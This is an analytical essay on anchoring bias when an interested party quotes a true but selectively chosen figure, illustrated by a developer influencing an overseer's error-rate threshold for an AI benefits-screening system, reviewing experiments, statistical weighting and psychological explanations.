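# Anchoring on accurate but strategically chosen reference numbers

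## What anchoring is, and why accurate numbers are a separate case

Anchoring is the tendency to make an estimate, or set a limit, that is too close to a number seen beforehand. Psychologists have studied it for about fifty years, and many of their best-known experiments used numbers that came from a wheel of fortune or that the experimenters made up. Outside the laboratory, the number is often accurate and often comes from someone who wants a particular answer.

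In an invented case, an overseer has to decide what error rate to tolerate in an AI system that screens applications for disability benefits. The developer prefers a lenient limit. Its records show that five earlier versions of the system wrongly rejected 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5 and 7 percent of valid applications, and it tells the overseer only about the 7. The figure is correct and describes the same kind of system doing the same work. The overseer had been thinking of a limit near 2 percent and settles on 4.

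The 7 percent is a *reference number*, a figure that a person sees before making an estimate or setting a limit. The version it describes is the *comparator*, and because an interested party picked that version from several true ones, it is a *selected comparator*. The limit is an *oversight threshold*, above which the overseer requires action. The overseer's first idea was five percentage points away from the reference number, and the overseer moved two points toward it, giving the number a *weight* of 40 percent. Whether that was too much is harder to judge than it looks, and the classic experiments were designed to avoid the question.

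### The wheel of fortune

The most famous of these experiments appears in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants watched an experimenter spin a wheel of fortune marked with numbers up to 100. The wheel looked random but was rigged to stop only at 10 or 65, as *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) notes. Participants then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that saw 10 and 45 percent in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

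The two starting numbers were 55 points apart and the two medians 20 points apart, so a little over a third of the difference on the wheel carried over into the answers. A wheel spin provides no information about the United Nations, so its correct weight is zero and any effect it has on the answers is a mistake.

Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, a review of this research, call such a number uninformative. They define anchoring as an influence that leaves the final judgment "too close to the anchor", and the word "too" matters, because it presupposes some standard of how close would have been right. An *informative anchor* is a reference number that is relevant evidence about the quantity in question, and for it the standard is no longer zero. (Economists sometimes divide the terms differently. Ivanova-Stenzel and Seres (2019), in *Are Strategies Anchored?*, apply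 "informative" to a ceiling on bids in an auction, because the ceiling changes which bids the rules allow. They set it too high to affect a rational bid, so it was not evidence of how much to offer.)

In their abstract, Tversky and Kahneman describe adjustment from an anchor as something people usually do "when a relevant value is available". They call it and the paper's other mental shortcuts economical and usually effective. They did not think of anchoring as mainly a response to random numbers, so the wheel experiment that made it famous is a slightly odd example.

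*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, reports an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which is large by the conventions of psychology. But its evidence suggests that random numbers have smaller effects, or none. Numbers that seem meaningful may bias people more. Or it may be partly sensible for people to move their estimates further toward such numbers, because they often are meaningful. The average effect isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

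### Is it true, is it relevant, and who chose it?

Anchoring studies use very different kinds of numbers, which we can sort by asking three questions. The table gives the answers for four numbers, starting with the one from the wheel and ending with the developer's past rate.

| Reference number | Is it true? | Is it relevant? | Who chose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 65 on the wheel | Neither true nor false | No | The experimenters, though it looked like chance |
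| A listing price that researchers altered | No | Yes, if genuine | The researchers; in a real sale, the seller |
| A prosecutor's demand | A request, so neither | To some degree | The prosecutor, who wants a long sentence |
| A past error rate | Yes | Yes | The developer, who wants a lenient limit |

The altered listing price comes from an experiment by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, which Plous describes in a textbook chapter, *Anchoring and Adjustment*. Estate agents toured a house in Tucson that had been appraised at $135,000. Each received a ten-page packet of the usual market information, which differed only in the listing price, from $119,900 to $149,900. Agents given the highest price valued the house at about $14,500 more, on average, than agents given the lowest. The prices were false, but the agents could not have known that. A genuine listing price is useful evidence,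 and Mussweiler, Englich and Strack treat it as clearly informative in *Anchoring effect*. An agent who trusted the packet but gave the price no weight would have ignored relevant evidence.

A prosecutor's demand expresses a wish, though it may also rest on knowledge of the case and of what courts usually impose. Mussweiler and colleagues report a study in which trial judges, with more than 15 years of experience on average, considered a demand of either 34 or 12 months for the same crime. The judges who considered 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer, even though the demand came from a computer science student in the role of the prosecutor and so carried little or no expert knowledge. The prosecutor's interest in a harsher sentence was also obvious.

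A number's apparent relevance can also vary independently of its accuracy. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models saw the same numbers labeled either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as coming from a reliable reference source. The label changed how relevant the numbers looked, but they were off from the truth by a factor of 1.5 in both cases.

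The reverse case, an accurate number that is poor evidence, occurs in court. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) reports a series of studies in which over six hundred trial judges in three countries decided hypothetical cases. Judges awarded more compensation when they learned that the law capped such awards. Within the hypothetical case, the cap was a correct statement of the law and mattered as an upper limit, but it was not evidence of how badly the plaintiff had been hurt.

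### Why the accurate case is harder

An estimate should move somewhat toward a relevant number, so movement alone doesn't prove an error. Chapman and Johnson give the example of someone valuing an inherited antique chair. A local dealer had a very similar chair in slightly better condition, so the owner starts from that price and subtracts something for the difference, which is a good method. Suppose the owner instead starts from the value of a chair on a television programme, which was worth thousands more because its designer had signed it, and subtracts too little for the missing signature. The resulting valuation is too high, even though the two starting prices could both be accurate. Identifying the error requires knowing roughly what a signature is worth.

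The overseer is in the same position. A careful judge who knew nothing about earlier versions should learn something from the 7 percent, perhaps about how hard the task is or what applicants have already had to put up with. How much the judge should learn depends on how reliable the figure is compared with what the judge already knew, and on a *selection discount*, the correction a reader should make because someone chose the number. If the overseer knew that the other four versions had rates of 2.5 percent or lower, the overseer would see that 7 percent was an exception. *Overweighting* means giving a number more weight than its reliability justifies, so saying that someone overweighted a number is a claim about the evidence as well as about the person.

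Researchers run into the same difficulty. In an earlier auction study, bidders saw a temporary price for buying the item outright. Ivanova-Stenzel and Seres point out that this price was informative, so nobody could separate the effect of its information from the effect of anchoring. Chapman and Johnson concentrate on irrelevant numbers partly for this reason. Another reason is that people tend to assume a speaker mentions a number because it is useful, and an obviously random number blocks that inference. Psychologists want to remove the inference from their experiments, but for an overseer it is part of the problem, because it is a fair assumption about a helpful colleague but a poor one about a developer with five rates to choose from.

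One way to show that people can misuse relevant numbers is to keep the information the same and change only its order. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave another group the same product written from 1 up to 8. Multiplying the first few numbers gives an accurate and relevant partial result, which is larger in the descending version. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one, while the correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had the same eight numbers, so the evidence couldn't justify the difference between their estimates.

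The effect of a selected comparator can't be tested as cleanly, because an overseer who hears "7 percent" and one who hears "1.5 percent" know different true things, and sensible people who know different things may set different limits. *Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019) reports an experiment that comes close to this situation. Players of a mobile prediction game had to guess how long a flight from Toronto to Paris would take the following Thursday. All of them saw the previous Thursday's time, 6 hours 36 minutes. Those who unlocked a second hint saw either the longest flight in a ten-day period, 6:51, or the shortest, 6:23. Both hints were true and relevant, but they were assigned at random, not chosen by someone with a stake in the answer. Each was also labelled as the longest or the shortest, so an attentive player could discount it, whereas the developer's 7 percent had no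 such label.

The flight took 7 hours 4 minutes, so if the longest time pulled a player's guess upward, the guess moved in the right direction, whether or not the player's reasoning was good. The accuracy of a single guess does not show whether a person weighed the evidence well.

A limit cannot be checked against a later measurement, as an estimate of flight time can. It also has no correct value that anyone can look up, unlike the share of African countries in the United Nations. A tolerable error rate depends on the consequences of errors, who bears them and what the alternatives are. Rachlinski and colleagues see a similar difficulty in court. They say the justice system works as though every case had a correct sentence or award, which judges measure with some error. They argue that judges instead construct the number case by case, and so are open to whatever figures happen to be around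 at the time. If that is true of experienced judges with a penal code to consult, it is plausibly also true of an overseer setting a threshold for a technology with a short record.

Fact-checking, the usual safeguard against bad numbers, also fails here. A fact-checker who compares the 7 percent with the developer's records will find that they match. The developer left out four other rates but made no claim about them that anyone could check.

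### Neither lying nor reframing

To lie about the past rate, the developer would have to give a figure it believed to be false. The 7 percent comes from the records, so the developer has not lied about it, although an overseer who later saw the full list might well feel misled.

This also differs from framing, which Yasseri and Reher define as "the presentation of identical information in different ways". Saying that the system wrongly rejected 7 percent of valid applications gives the same information as saying that it accepted 93 percent of them. A reader can get either figure from the other by subtraction, so reacting differently to the two is inconsistent. But the rates of 7 percent and 1.5 percent belong to different versions of the system, and neither can be calculated from the other. An overseer who has only the 7 percent rate cannot work out the other four rates, however carefully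 they reason.

### Assimilation and contrast

*Assimilation* is the movement of a judgment toward a reference number. Anchoring is assimilation that goes further than the information in the number justifies. *Contrast* is the movement of a judgment away from the reference number, so that a quantity seems smaller next to something large or larger next to something small.

Imhoff and Barker (2023), in *Connecting the dots*, illustrate both effects with a police officer who has to estimate the size of a protest near a counter-protest. If a colleague reports that the counter-protest has 150,000 people, that figure tends to draw the officer's estimate up. If the officer sees the huge crowd instead, the protest beside it tends to look small, and the estimate goes down. Their experiments used patterns of dots instead of crowds and found the same difference between numerals and visible quantities.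 Skog, Marsh and Sörqvist (2026) explain in *Carbon footprint judgments in context* that which effect occurs can also depend on whether people mentally include the comparator in what they are judging or use it as a separate standard for comparison.

A developer who chooses the comparator can benefit from both assimilation and contrast. Suppose the developer's newest version wrongly rejects 3 percent of valid applications. Assimilation toward the 7 percent figure would raise the limit the overseer is willing to set, and contrast with it would make the new version's 3 percent look low.

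## How far an accurate number should move an estimate

The overseer in the earlier example gave the developer's 7 percent a weight of 40 percent. A standard statistical formula for combining two imperfect estimates defines what it would mean for that weight to be too high.

The formula applies to estimates of fact. A limit also depends on how much harm errors do, but an overseer who sets one usually starts from a factual estimate. Here that estimate is of the *typical rate*, the average share of valid applications that systems of this kind wrongly reject.

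### The correct weight

Call the overseer's own estimate of the typical rate P and the reference number A. If the overseer gives the reference number a weight of w, the new estimate is

(1 − w)P + wA.

Both P and A will miss the truth by some amount. Suppose the misses are unbiased, meaning that they average zero over many cases, and independent, meaning that one miss reveals nothing about the other. The variance of each number is then its average squared miss, and the variance of the new estimate is

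(1 − w)² var(P) + w² var(A).

Raising w shrinks the part that comes from the overseer's own error and enlarges the part that comes from the reference number. The total is smallest when (1 − w) var(P) equals w var(A), which gives

correct weight = var(P) / (var(P) + var(A)).

If the errors also follow a normal distribution, no other way of combining the two numbers does better on average. The less the overseer knows, the larger var(P) is and the further the overseer should move their estimate toward the reference number. The same weight can therefore be too large for an expert and too small for a novice.

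Suppose an overseer's own estimate is 2 percent and the reference number is 6 percent. The overseer's estimates are typically off by about 1.15 percentage points (a variance of 1.33), and reference numbers of this kind are typically off by 2 points (a variance of 4). The correct weight on the reference number is 1.33 / (1.33 + 4), or 0.25, so the new estimate should be 3 percent. An overseer who uses a weight of 0.5 ends up at 4 percent, one point too high.

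Using the number with the correct weight cuts the overseer's expected squared error from 1.33 to 1.00. A weight of 0.5, twice the correct weight, raises it back to 1.33. In general, doubling the correct weight gives the same expected squared error as ignoring the number.

A perfectly accurate reference number can still have a variance of 4. Even if the developer counted every wrongful rejection correctly, rates differ between versions, and var(A) measures how far one version's rate tends to lie from the typical rate.

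The correct weight also depends on whether the errors in the overseer's estimate and the reference number are independent. If the overseer's estimate came partly from an earlier briefing by the developer, the two errors might have a correlation of 0.5. The correct weight would then drop from 0.25 to about 0.06, because the overseer's estimate already reflects most of the information in the reference number.

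### The largest of five

Now suppose the developer chooses which rate to quote from five equally relevant ones, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 4 percent (the typical rate) and a standard deviation of 2 points. A rate picked at random will be 4 percent on average. The largest of five normal draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who always quotes the largest will quote about 6.3 percent on average. The selection discount is the difference between these averages, 2.3 points.

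An overseer who gives the number the correct weight of 0.25 but doesn't discount it for being strategically chosen moves their estimate about 0.58 points further than they would have for a randomly chosen number. At a weight of 0.5, the difference is about 1.16 points.

Overweighting a number means misjudging how reliable it is, while omitting the discount means misjudging which way it is likely to be wrong. Suppose many overseers start with unbiased estimates of their own. If they overweight a randomly picked number, their new estimates will be more scattered than they should be, but no higher on average. If they omit the discount for a selected number, their new estimates will be too high on average, whatever weight they give it.

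The errors also make each other worse. An overseer who starts at 2 percent and gives a randomly picked number the correct weight ends up at 2.5 percent on average. Overweighting alone adds 0.5 points to this and omitting the discount alone adds 0.58, but making both errors adds 1.66. An overseer who learns to halve the weight but still omits the discount is 0.58 points too high.

The discount grows with the number of rates the developer had to choose from, though not very steeply. It is 1.1 points for the larger of two rates, 3.1 for the largest of ten and 3.7 for the largest of twenty. An overseer who guesses that there were ten when there were five subtracts less than a point too much. The spread of the rates matters more, because doubling the standard deviation doubles the discount. An overseer can learn almost nothing about the spread from one quoted rate.

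### What a rational reader assumes about an interested source

A careful overseer would wonder why the developer mentioned this rate and not another. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled this reasoning for the case where both sides are fully rational. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them, and the buyer can tell when something is missing. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

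Economists call this unravelling. In the first example, the five rates were 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5 and 7 percent, and a high past rate helps a developer who wants a lenient limit. If the overseer knows that five rates exist but hears only the 7, the overseer assumes the other four were zero. The developer then gains by revealing the 2.5, and for the same reason reveals both 2s and finally the 1.5.

The argument holds only under strong assumptions. The overseer must know how many rates exist and which way the developer wants the limit to go, and must be able to verify what the developer discloses. Disclosure must also take the developer no money or effort. Milgrom notes that the buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An overseer who has never heard of the other four versions cannot become suspicious when the developer leaves them out.

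The theory also assumes a level of scepticism that readers may not have. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a laboratory experiment in which some senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. These senders expected receivers to become more suspicious of anything missing, so they disclosed more unfavourable information, but the receivers did not become more suspicious.

Unravelling can also fail because the reader has limited time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. In equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that every hidden item is no better than the worst one shown. A developer that quotes its highest rate to an overseer who can consider only one number does the same. A rational overseer treats the figure as the highest of five and discounts it accordingly.

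After the discount, a number picked in this way can be better or worse evidence than a random one. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) prove in *Strategic Sample Selection* that this depends on the shape of the distribution. If the noise is normal, the highest of several draws is more informative than one random draw, provided the reader knows how many draws there were. The highest of five normal draws varies less from one set of five to the next than a single draw does. In the example its variance is 1.8, compared with 4 for a random pick. An overseer who subtracts 2.3 points should therefore give the result a weight of about 0.43, compared with 0.25 for a random pick.

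The result reverses with exponential noise, where most values are low and a few are very high. If the five rates had an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, the variance of the largest would be about 5.9, so even after a discount it would be a poorer guide than a random pick. Four rates of 2.5 percent or less and one of 7 percent look more like an exponential distribution than a normal one. I suspect failure rates often do, though five numbers are weak evidence.

 

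Di Tillio and colleagues also consider readers who do not know how many draws the sender chose from. This uncertainty tends to hurt them, although a selected number can still be more useful than a random one.

### When a biased number still helps

An overseer who does not discount the number may still make a better estimate than one who never saw it. Expected squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance, so a number that adds bias can still reduce the error if it lowers the variance by more than it raises the squared bias. The table applies this to the running example, in which the typical rate is 4 percent.

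| What the overseer does | Bias (points) | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the number | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Gives a random pick a weight of 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gives a random pick a weight of 0.5 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Gives the largest of five a weight of 0.25, with no discount | 0.58 | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| Gives the largest of five a weight of 0.5, with no discount | 1.16 | 0.78 | 2.13 |
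| Subtracts 2.3 from the largest of five and gives the result a weight of 0.43 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

An overseer who takes the developer's number at face value and gives it a weight of 0.25 has an expected squared error of 1.20, which is lower than if they ignored the number. With a weight of 0.5, the error rises to 2.13, which is much higher than if they ignored it. Courts face the same trade-off when they use past cases to guide jury awards, since a slightly slanted set of cases may still make awards more consistent.

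Di Tillio and colleagues find something similar for decisions to accept or reject. Suppose an evaluator who is inclined to reject sees the better of two results but thinks it was picked at random. If the noise is normally distributed, the evaluator can make better decisions than if the result really had been picked at random, because the benefit of fewer wrongful rejections can outweigh the harm of more wrongful acceptances.

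Squared error on a single decision, however, understates how much bias matters over many decisions. Over a hundred independent decisions, the variance mostly averages out, but the bias remains. If an agency always took the largest rate at face value and gave it a weight of 0.25, its estimates would be about 0.58 points too high on average, a bias that always favours the developers. Over all its decisions, the agency would do better to ignore the numbers.

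### Looking for overweighting in real forecasts

Outside invented examples, researchers can't look up the two variances, but they can check whether the reference number predicts people's errors. Economists who forecast official statistics are convenient to study because they all know last month's figure. That figure is relevant and accurate (though statisticians may later revise it), and no interested party selected it.

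Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices*, examined average forecasts of ten monthly American series from the early 1990s to 2006. They modelled each forecast as a weighted average of the best available forecast and a past value, which was either last month's figure or a three-month average. The best forecast already accounts for the evidence in the past value, so any further weight on that value is too much.

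Researchers cannot observe the best forecast directly, but they can work out the extra weight forecasters put on last month's figure. They compare how far forecasts move from that figure with how far they miss the outcome. Suppose an index stood at 100 last month and the best forecast for this month is 110. Forecasters who put an extra 40 percent weight on last month's figure will predict 106, a move of 6 points. The outcome will be 110 on average, so it will tend to be another 4 points in the same direction. The ratio of 4 to 6 equals the ratio of the 40 percent weight to the remaining 60 percent.

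For consumer confidence this ratio was 0.71, which implies an excess weight of roughly 40 percent. The excess was about 20 percent for retail sales and typically around 30 percent. The pattern was statistically significant in eight of the ten series. Bond traders apparently allowed for the anchoring. In the minutes around each release, Treasury yields responded to the unpredictable part of the miss, but Campbell and Sharpe found no significant response to the part that anchoring had made predictable.

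Hess and Orbe (2011), in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?*, object that the test makes knowledge look like bias. Analysts use news and other statistics that the test leaves out, so their forecasts can differ from past values for good reasons. Hess and Orbe ran the test on 23 series and found significant results in 18, two of them in the opposite direction to anchoring. They then used the estimated bias to correct each forecast, relying only on data available at the time. The corrections significantly improved the forecasts for two series, significantly worsened them for two and made no significant difference for the other 19. The analysts also had smaller errors in every series than a statistical model based on past values. Hess and Orbe conclude that the bias is a statistical artefact.

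Their mathematics doesn't quite support that conclusion. They split the test result into two parts, one reflecting poor use of past values and the other reflecting analysts' additional information. They find that the second part accounts for more than half of the result in 11 of the 16 series that seemed to show anchoring. But in their formula, that part is positive only if the covariance between the additional information in the forecasts and the news in the outcome is larger than the variance of that information plus a term they expect to be small. If analysts made the best use of what they knew, the covariance and the variance would be equal.

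A positive value therefore suggests that analysts had good information but adjusted their forecasts too little. If an analyst's information justifies raising a forecast by 10 points and the analyst raises it by 6, the forecast may easily beat a model that lacks the information. But it is still too close to last month's figure, which is what Campbell and Sharpe mean by anchoring.

The failed corrections are better evidence for Hess and Orbe, but corrections could also fail if the bias is real. In Campbell and Sharpe's data, the bias explained about 11 percent of the variance of the misses on average, so even a perfect correction would shrink the typical miss by only about 6 percent. A correction estimated from ten years of monthly figures could be imprecise enough to lose that gain.

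Averaging could also explain the predictable errors, since both pairs of researchers studied the mean or median of many forecasts. Suppose each forecaster has a private clue about this month's figure that is as reliable as last month's figure, and sensibly gives each a weight of one half. Errors in the private clues largely cancel across forecasters, so the average clue is very accurate, but the average forecast still lies halfway between that clue and last month's figure. The average forecast is then too close to last month's figure even though no forecaster has made a mistake. Predictable errors in an average are therefore weak evidence that any one person gives the reference number too much weight.

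### The case that anchoring is sensible updating

Some of what psychologists call anchoring may be Bayesian reasoning, which means revising beliefs by the rules of probability. People tend to move further toward a reference number when the quantity is unfamiliar, as the weight formula recommends. Jeff Fuhrer, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, similarly suggests that staying close to the latest median forecast may be a simple way for forecasters who do not know the true structure of the economy to use the information in the median. In experiments on advice, people often give another person's estimate too little weight, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to give reference numbers too much.

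Almost any weight is correct for someone with suitable beliefs about the number, so this defence can be tested only when an experimenter controls the information. The answers in the wheel of fortune experiment can be defended only by supposing that participants thought the wheel was informative. That reply doesn't work for the two multiplication problems, because they contained identical information. A defender might instead say that stopping early is reasonable with five seconds and limited mental effort, but that would justify the shortcut rather than the estimate it produced.

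*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the source had a stake in the estimate and the correct answer was known. The experimenters assigned each of 414 students to be a sender or a receiver. The sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow, which were equally likely, and saw some balls drawn from it. In a red urn, 45 percent of the balls had the letter A, compared with 10 percent in a yellow one. The sender could show the receiver a limited number of the drawn balls but could not alter them. The receiver then guessed the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more when the guess was higher.

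If the sender has only one ball and it is an A, the probability that the urn is red is 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82, which was also the receivers' average guess. If the sender can choose one ball from 50, even a yellow urn will almost always supply an A. An A from a sender who always shows the best ball is then almost no evidence that the urn is red, so the guess should be close to 0.5. The receivers' average guess was 0.64.

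Some senders were reluctant to mislead and held back their best balls when the urn was yellow, so an A was slightly stronger evidence than the theory implies. Farina and colleagues therefore compared receivers with an ideal reader who knew how the senders actually behaved. For messages of similar quality, going from one available ball to 50 lowered receivers' guesses by 17 percentage points, about two thirds of the 26 points it should have. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, another experiment on selected evidence, also found that the people who chose the evidence behaved as theory predicts, while those who evaluated it departed significantly from the theory.

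The urn results support part of the Bayesian defence, because receivers gave an unselected A the correct weight and became more sceptical as selection increased. Their main error was discounting too little for selection, even though they knew exactly how many balls the sender had and saw all of them after every round. An overseer who hears a single past error rate usually has neither advantage.

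## Why numbers pull estimates: the psychological explanations

The receivers in the urn experiment knew that senders picked which balls to show, and they still discounted too little. Psychologists have proposed five main explanations for why people's estimates end up too close to a number they have seen. The explanations differ on whether hearing "7 percent" changes what an overseer believes or only the figure the overseer writes down, and therefore on whether a warning would help. Most of the experiments behind these explanations used random or invented numbers, so applying them to a true number chosen by an interested party takes some guesswork.

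### Stopping at the first plausible value

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number and adjust away from it, but not far enough. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later broke this process into steps, which Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. A person asks whether the starting number is plausible. If it isn't, they move away from it and ask again, stopping at the first value that seems plausible. Suppose the overseer finds any typical rate from 1 to 4 percent plausible. They would adjust down to 4 percent if they started from 7, and up to 1 percent if they started from 0.5.

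If this is what happens, the overseer learns nothing from the 7 percent. They already thought 4 percent was possible, and the starting point only determined which end of the range they reached first. A false figure of 7 percent would have had the same effect, and so would a rate of 12 percent. A warning could help if it indicated which way to adjust. "Beware of anchoring" doesn't, but "the developer wants a lenient limit" gives the overseer a reason to keep moving down past 4.

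Some evidence fits this account well. Americans estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often start from 212°F, the boiling point at sea level, and work down. That starting number is true and relevant, and nobody with an interest in the answer picked it. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder et al., 2017) reviews experiments in which paying people for accuracy made them adjust further from starting numbers they had thought of themselves. When the experimenter supplies the number, payment usually makes no difference, but experiments by Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson suggest that it does if people know which way to adjust.

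If people adjust step by step from a number, hurrying them should leave their estimates closer to it. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one study, people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the river was longer or shorter than some figure. The hints were true, but the researchers had set the figures at about half or double the real length. Anchoring was strong, but people who had two minutes for the whole task did not anchor significantly more than people with unlimited time. Across the four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02. Because the theory includes no estimate of how long a step takes, a defender could say that the steps are too quick for these time limits to matter, but that would make the theory very hard to test.

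Anchoring can also appear before a person makes an estimate. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) describes an experiment by Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman, who collected one group's guesses about quantities such as the height of Mount Everest. They picked a number that only 15 percent of the guesses fell below, and asked a second group whether the true value was above or below it. If the number had no influence, about 15 percent should have said "below", but far more did. These people had not adjusted anything, so insufficient adjustment can't be the only cause of anchoring.

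### Recalling facts that fit the number

Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, argue that the comparison itself causes anchoring. Someone deciding whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles considers whether it could be 3,000 miles long and looks for facts that would fit, such as the distance from the north of the United States to the south. If the number were 200 miles, they might think of the length of Louisiana instead. Whatever facts they found are still fresh when they make their own estimate, so they rely on them too much.

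Chapman and Johnson give the example of putting a price on a bus trip. A low number may bring to mind a crowded city bus with hard plastic seats, while a high one may bring to mind a tour bus with reclining velour seats and a bar. Similarly, an overseer who hears "7 percent" may think of illegible medical records and rare conditions, and conclude that screening applications is very hard. Everything the overseer remembers may be true, but they have given less thought to the many easy cases.

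Here the number changes the overseer's beliefs. A warning about the developer's motives might come too late, because the facts about medical records don't depend on the developer's honesty. Thinking of facts that point away from the number should work better. Chapman and Johnson found that anchoring fell when they prompted people to consider how the item differed from the anchor. Prompts to consider similarities had no effect, presumably because people were already considering them.

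Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, tested selective recall by asking people whether the average annual temperature in New York City was higher or lower than 102°F, which is far too high. To answer, people presumably thought of hot days. Those who then estimated the average winter temperature gave about 35°F, compared with just under 30°F for people who had seen no number. But the question did not raise estimates of the summer temperature, perhaps because anyone estimating it would think of hot days anyway. A figure of −4°F lowered estimates for summer but not for winter. Insufficient adjustment should have moved both estimates toward the number in both cases.

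Other tests have gone against the theory. Harris and colleagues (2019) looked for signs of selective recall in five experiments and found none. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* reports a study in which people compared something with a number and then named an example from the same category. The number did not bring matching examples to mind. Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified. That may be too strong, since the New York results are hard to explain without it, but the theory can no longer serve as the standard explanation of anchoring.

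### A distorted scale

People who have just estimated the weight of a raccoon give lower estimates for the weight of a giraffe. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon, who discovered this, think the smaller number changes how people use the scale, not how heavy they imagine a giraffe to be. Someone might normally consider 1,000 pounds a reasonable guess. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) explains that 1,000 pounds sounds heavier after a small number, so the person writes a lower figure for a giraffe they imagine to be just as heavy.

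Similarly, an overseer might feel that "a few" wrongful rejections are tolerable. After hearing 7 percent, the overseer may take "a few" to mean 4 percent instead of 2 percent. The overseer's limit has then changed even though their beliefs about the system haven't. Among a million valid applications, the higher limit allows 20,000 more wrongful rejections.

A warning about the developer would not correct this, because the overseer has no false belief about the developer's number. Restating the limit as a number of people might help, because Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, notes that in Frederick and Mochon's experiments a number usually had no effect on estimates made on a different scale. People's estimates of a camera's price also moved by a similar amount whether they had compared the number with the price of a camera or of a GPS device. This suggests that a comparator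 could move a limit without being relevant to it.

Bahník's own experiment is a problem for this theory. In Prague, 512 participants watched a simulated slot machine produce a random number from 1 to 1,000 and said whether an object, such as the Eiffel Tower, was larger or smaller than that number of meters. They did this for 13 objects, with a new number each time, and only then estimated the sizes, so twelve other questions on the same scale came between each comparison and the matching estimate. If numbers work by distorting the scale, the most recent ones should matter most. But the number from the preceding question had no clear effect, while estimates were about 234 meters higher when the number compared with that object was 1,000 than when it was 1.

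Frederick and Mochon could reply that participants remembered each number and thought of it again when they made the estimate. Bahník accepts that this is possible. He also cites *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, in which Harris and Speekenbrink found that a number can sometimes affect estimates on a different scale. Frederick and Mochon's theory does not allow for this effect.

### Assuming that the speaker had a reason

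Some anchoring could also occur because people assume that speakers mention numbers for a reason. An overseer may think that nobody would mention 7 percent unless it was near the usual rate. Lieder and colleagues point out that even a question can be a clue, because someone who asks whether a quantity is above or below a number has usually picked one worth considering.

This inference changes belief, and a warning about motives should weaken it more directly than the other mechanisms. An overseer who knows the developer wants a lenient limit has less reason to assume the figure is typical. In the urn experiment, such reasoning helped receivers, but they still adjusted too little.

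The inference can't account for all anchoring. Strack and Mussweiler asked people whether the river Elbe was longer or shorter than 45,000 kilometers, which is longer than the equator. Absurd numbers like this one moved estimates at least as much as plausible ones, although no sensible person would take them as hints. Participants in Bahník's experiment could also see that the numbers came from a slot machine.

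Telling people more about where a number came from can even strengthen anchoring. *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023) describes an online experiment in which people valued goods after seeing an uninformative number. The researchers varied how much participants learned about the process that produced the number. They expected more detail to reduce anchoring by making it harder to imagine that the number meant something, but anchoring became stronger. Perhaps the explanation drew attention to the number or made it seem more official. The number was not chosen by someone with a stake in the outcome, so the result may not carry over to a statement such as "the developer chose the highest of five rates". But it is a reason to test such statements before relying on them.

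### Thinking only as long as it pays

Lieder and colleagues offer a reason why a sensible person might adjust too little. Each further adjustment tends to make an estimate more accurate, but it takes time, and early adjustments usually help more than later ones. Someone who wants the best balance between accuracy and time should stop when the next improvement is no longer worth the time, which leaves the estimate somewhat too close to the starting number. Their mathematical model reproduces ten known findings about anchoring, including that paying people has a different effect when they think of the starting number themselves than when someone else supplies it.

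The argument depends partly on the starting number being a good one. The numbers people come up with themselves, like 212°F when estimating the boiling point of water on Everest, are usually relevant and fairly close to the answer, so stopping early causes little error. A developer who picks the highest of five rates moves the starting point further from the answer than usual, so an overseer who makes the usual effort to adjust will end up with a larger error.

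If overseers economize on effort, they should adjust more when the decision is important and they have plenty of time. A warning should help if it persuades them that more thought would be worthwhile. The evidence is mixed. Lieder and colleagues later found that people relied more on numerical anchors when taking longer was penalized, but Röseler and colleagues say the task was so unlike the usual ones that it may not have measured anchoring. Röseler and colleagues also found no effect of time pressure, which counts against both this model and the older account of insufficient adjustment.

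### What 2,601 measured effects show

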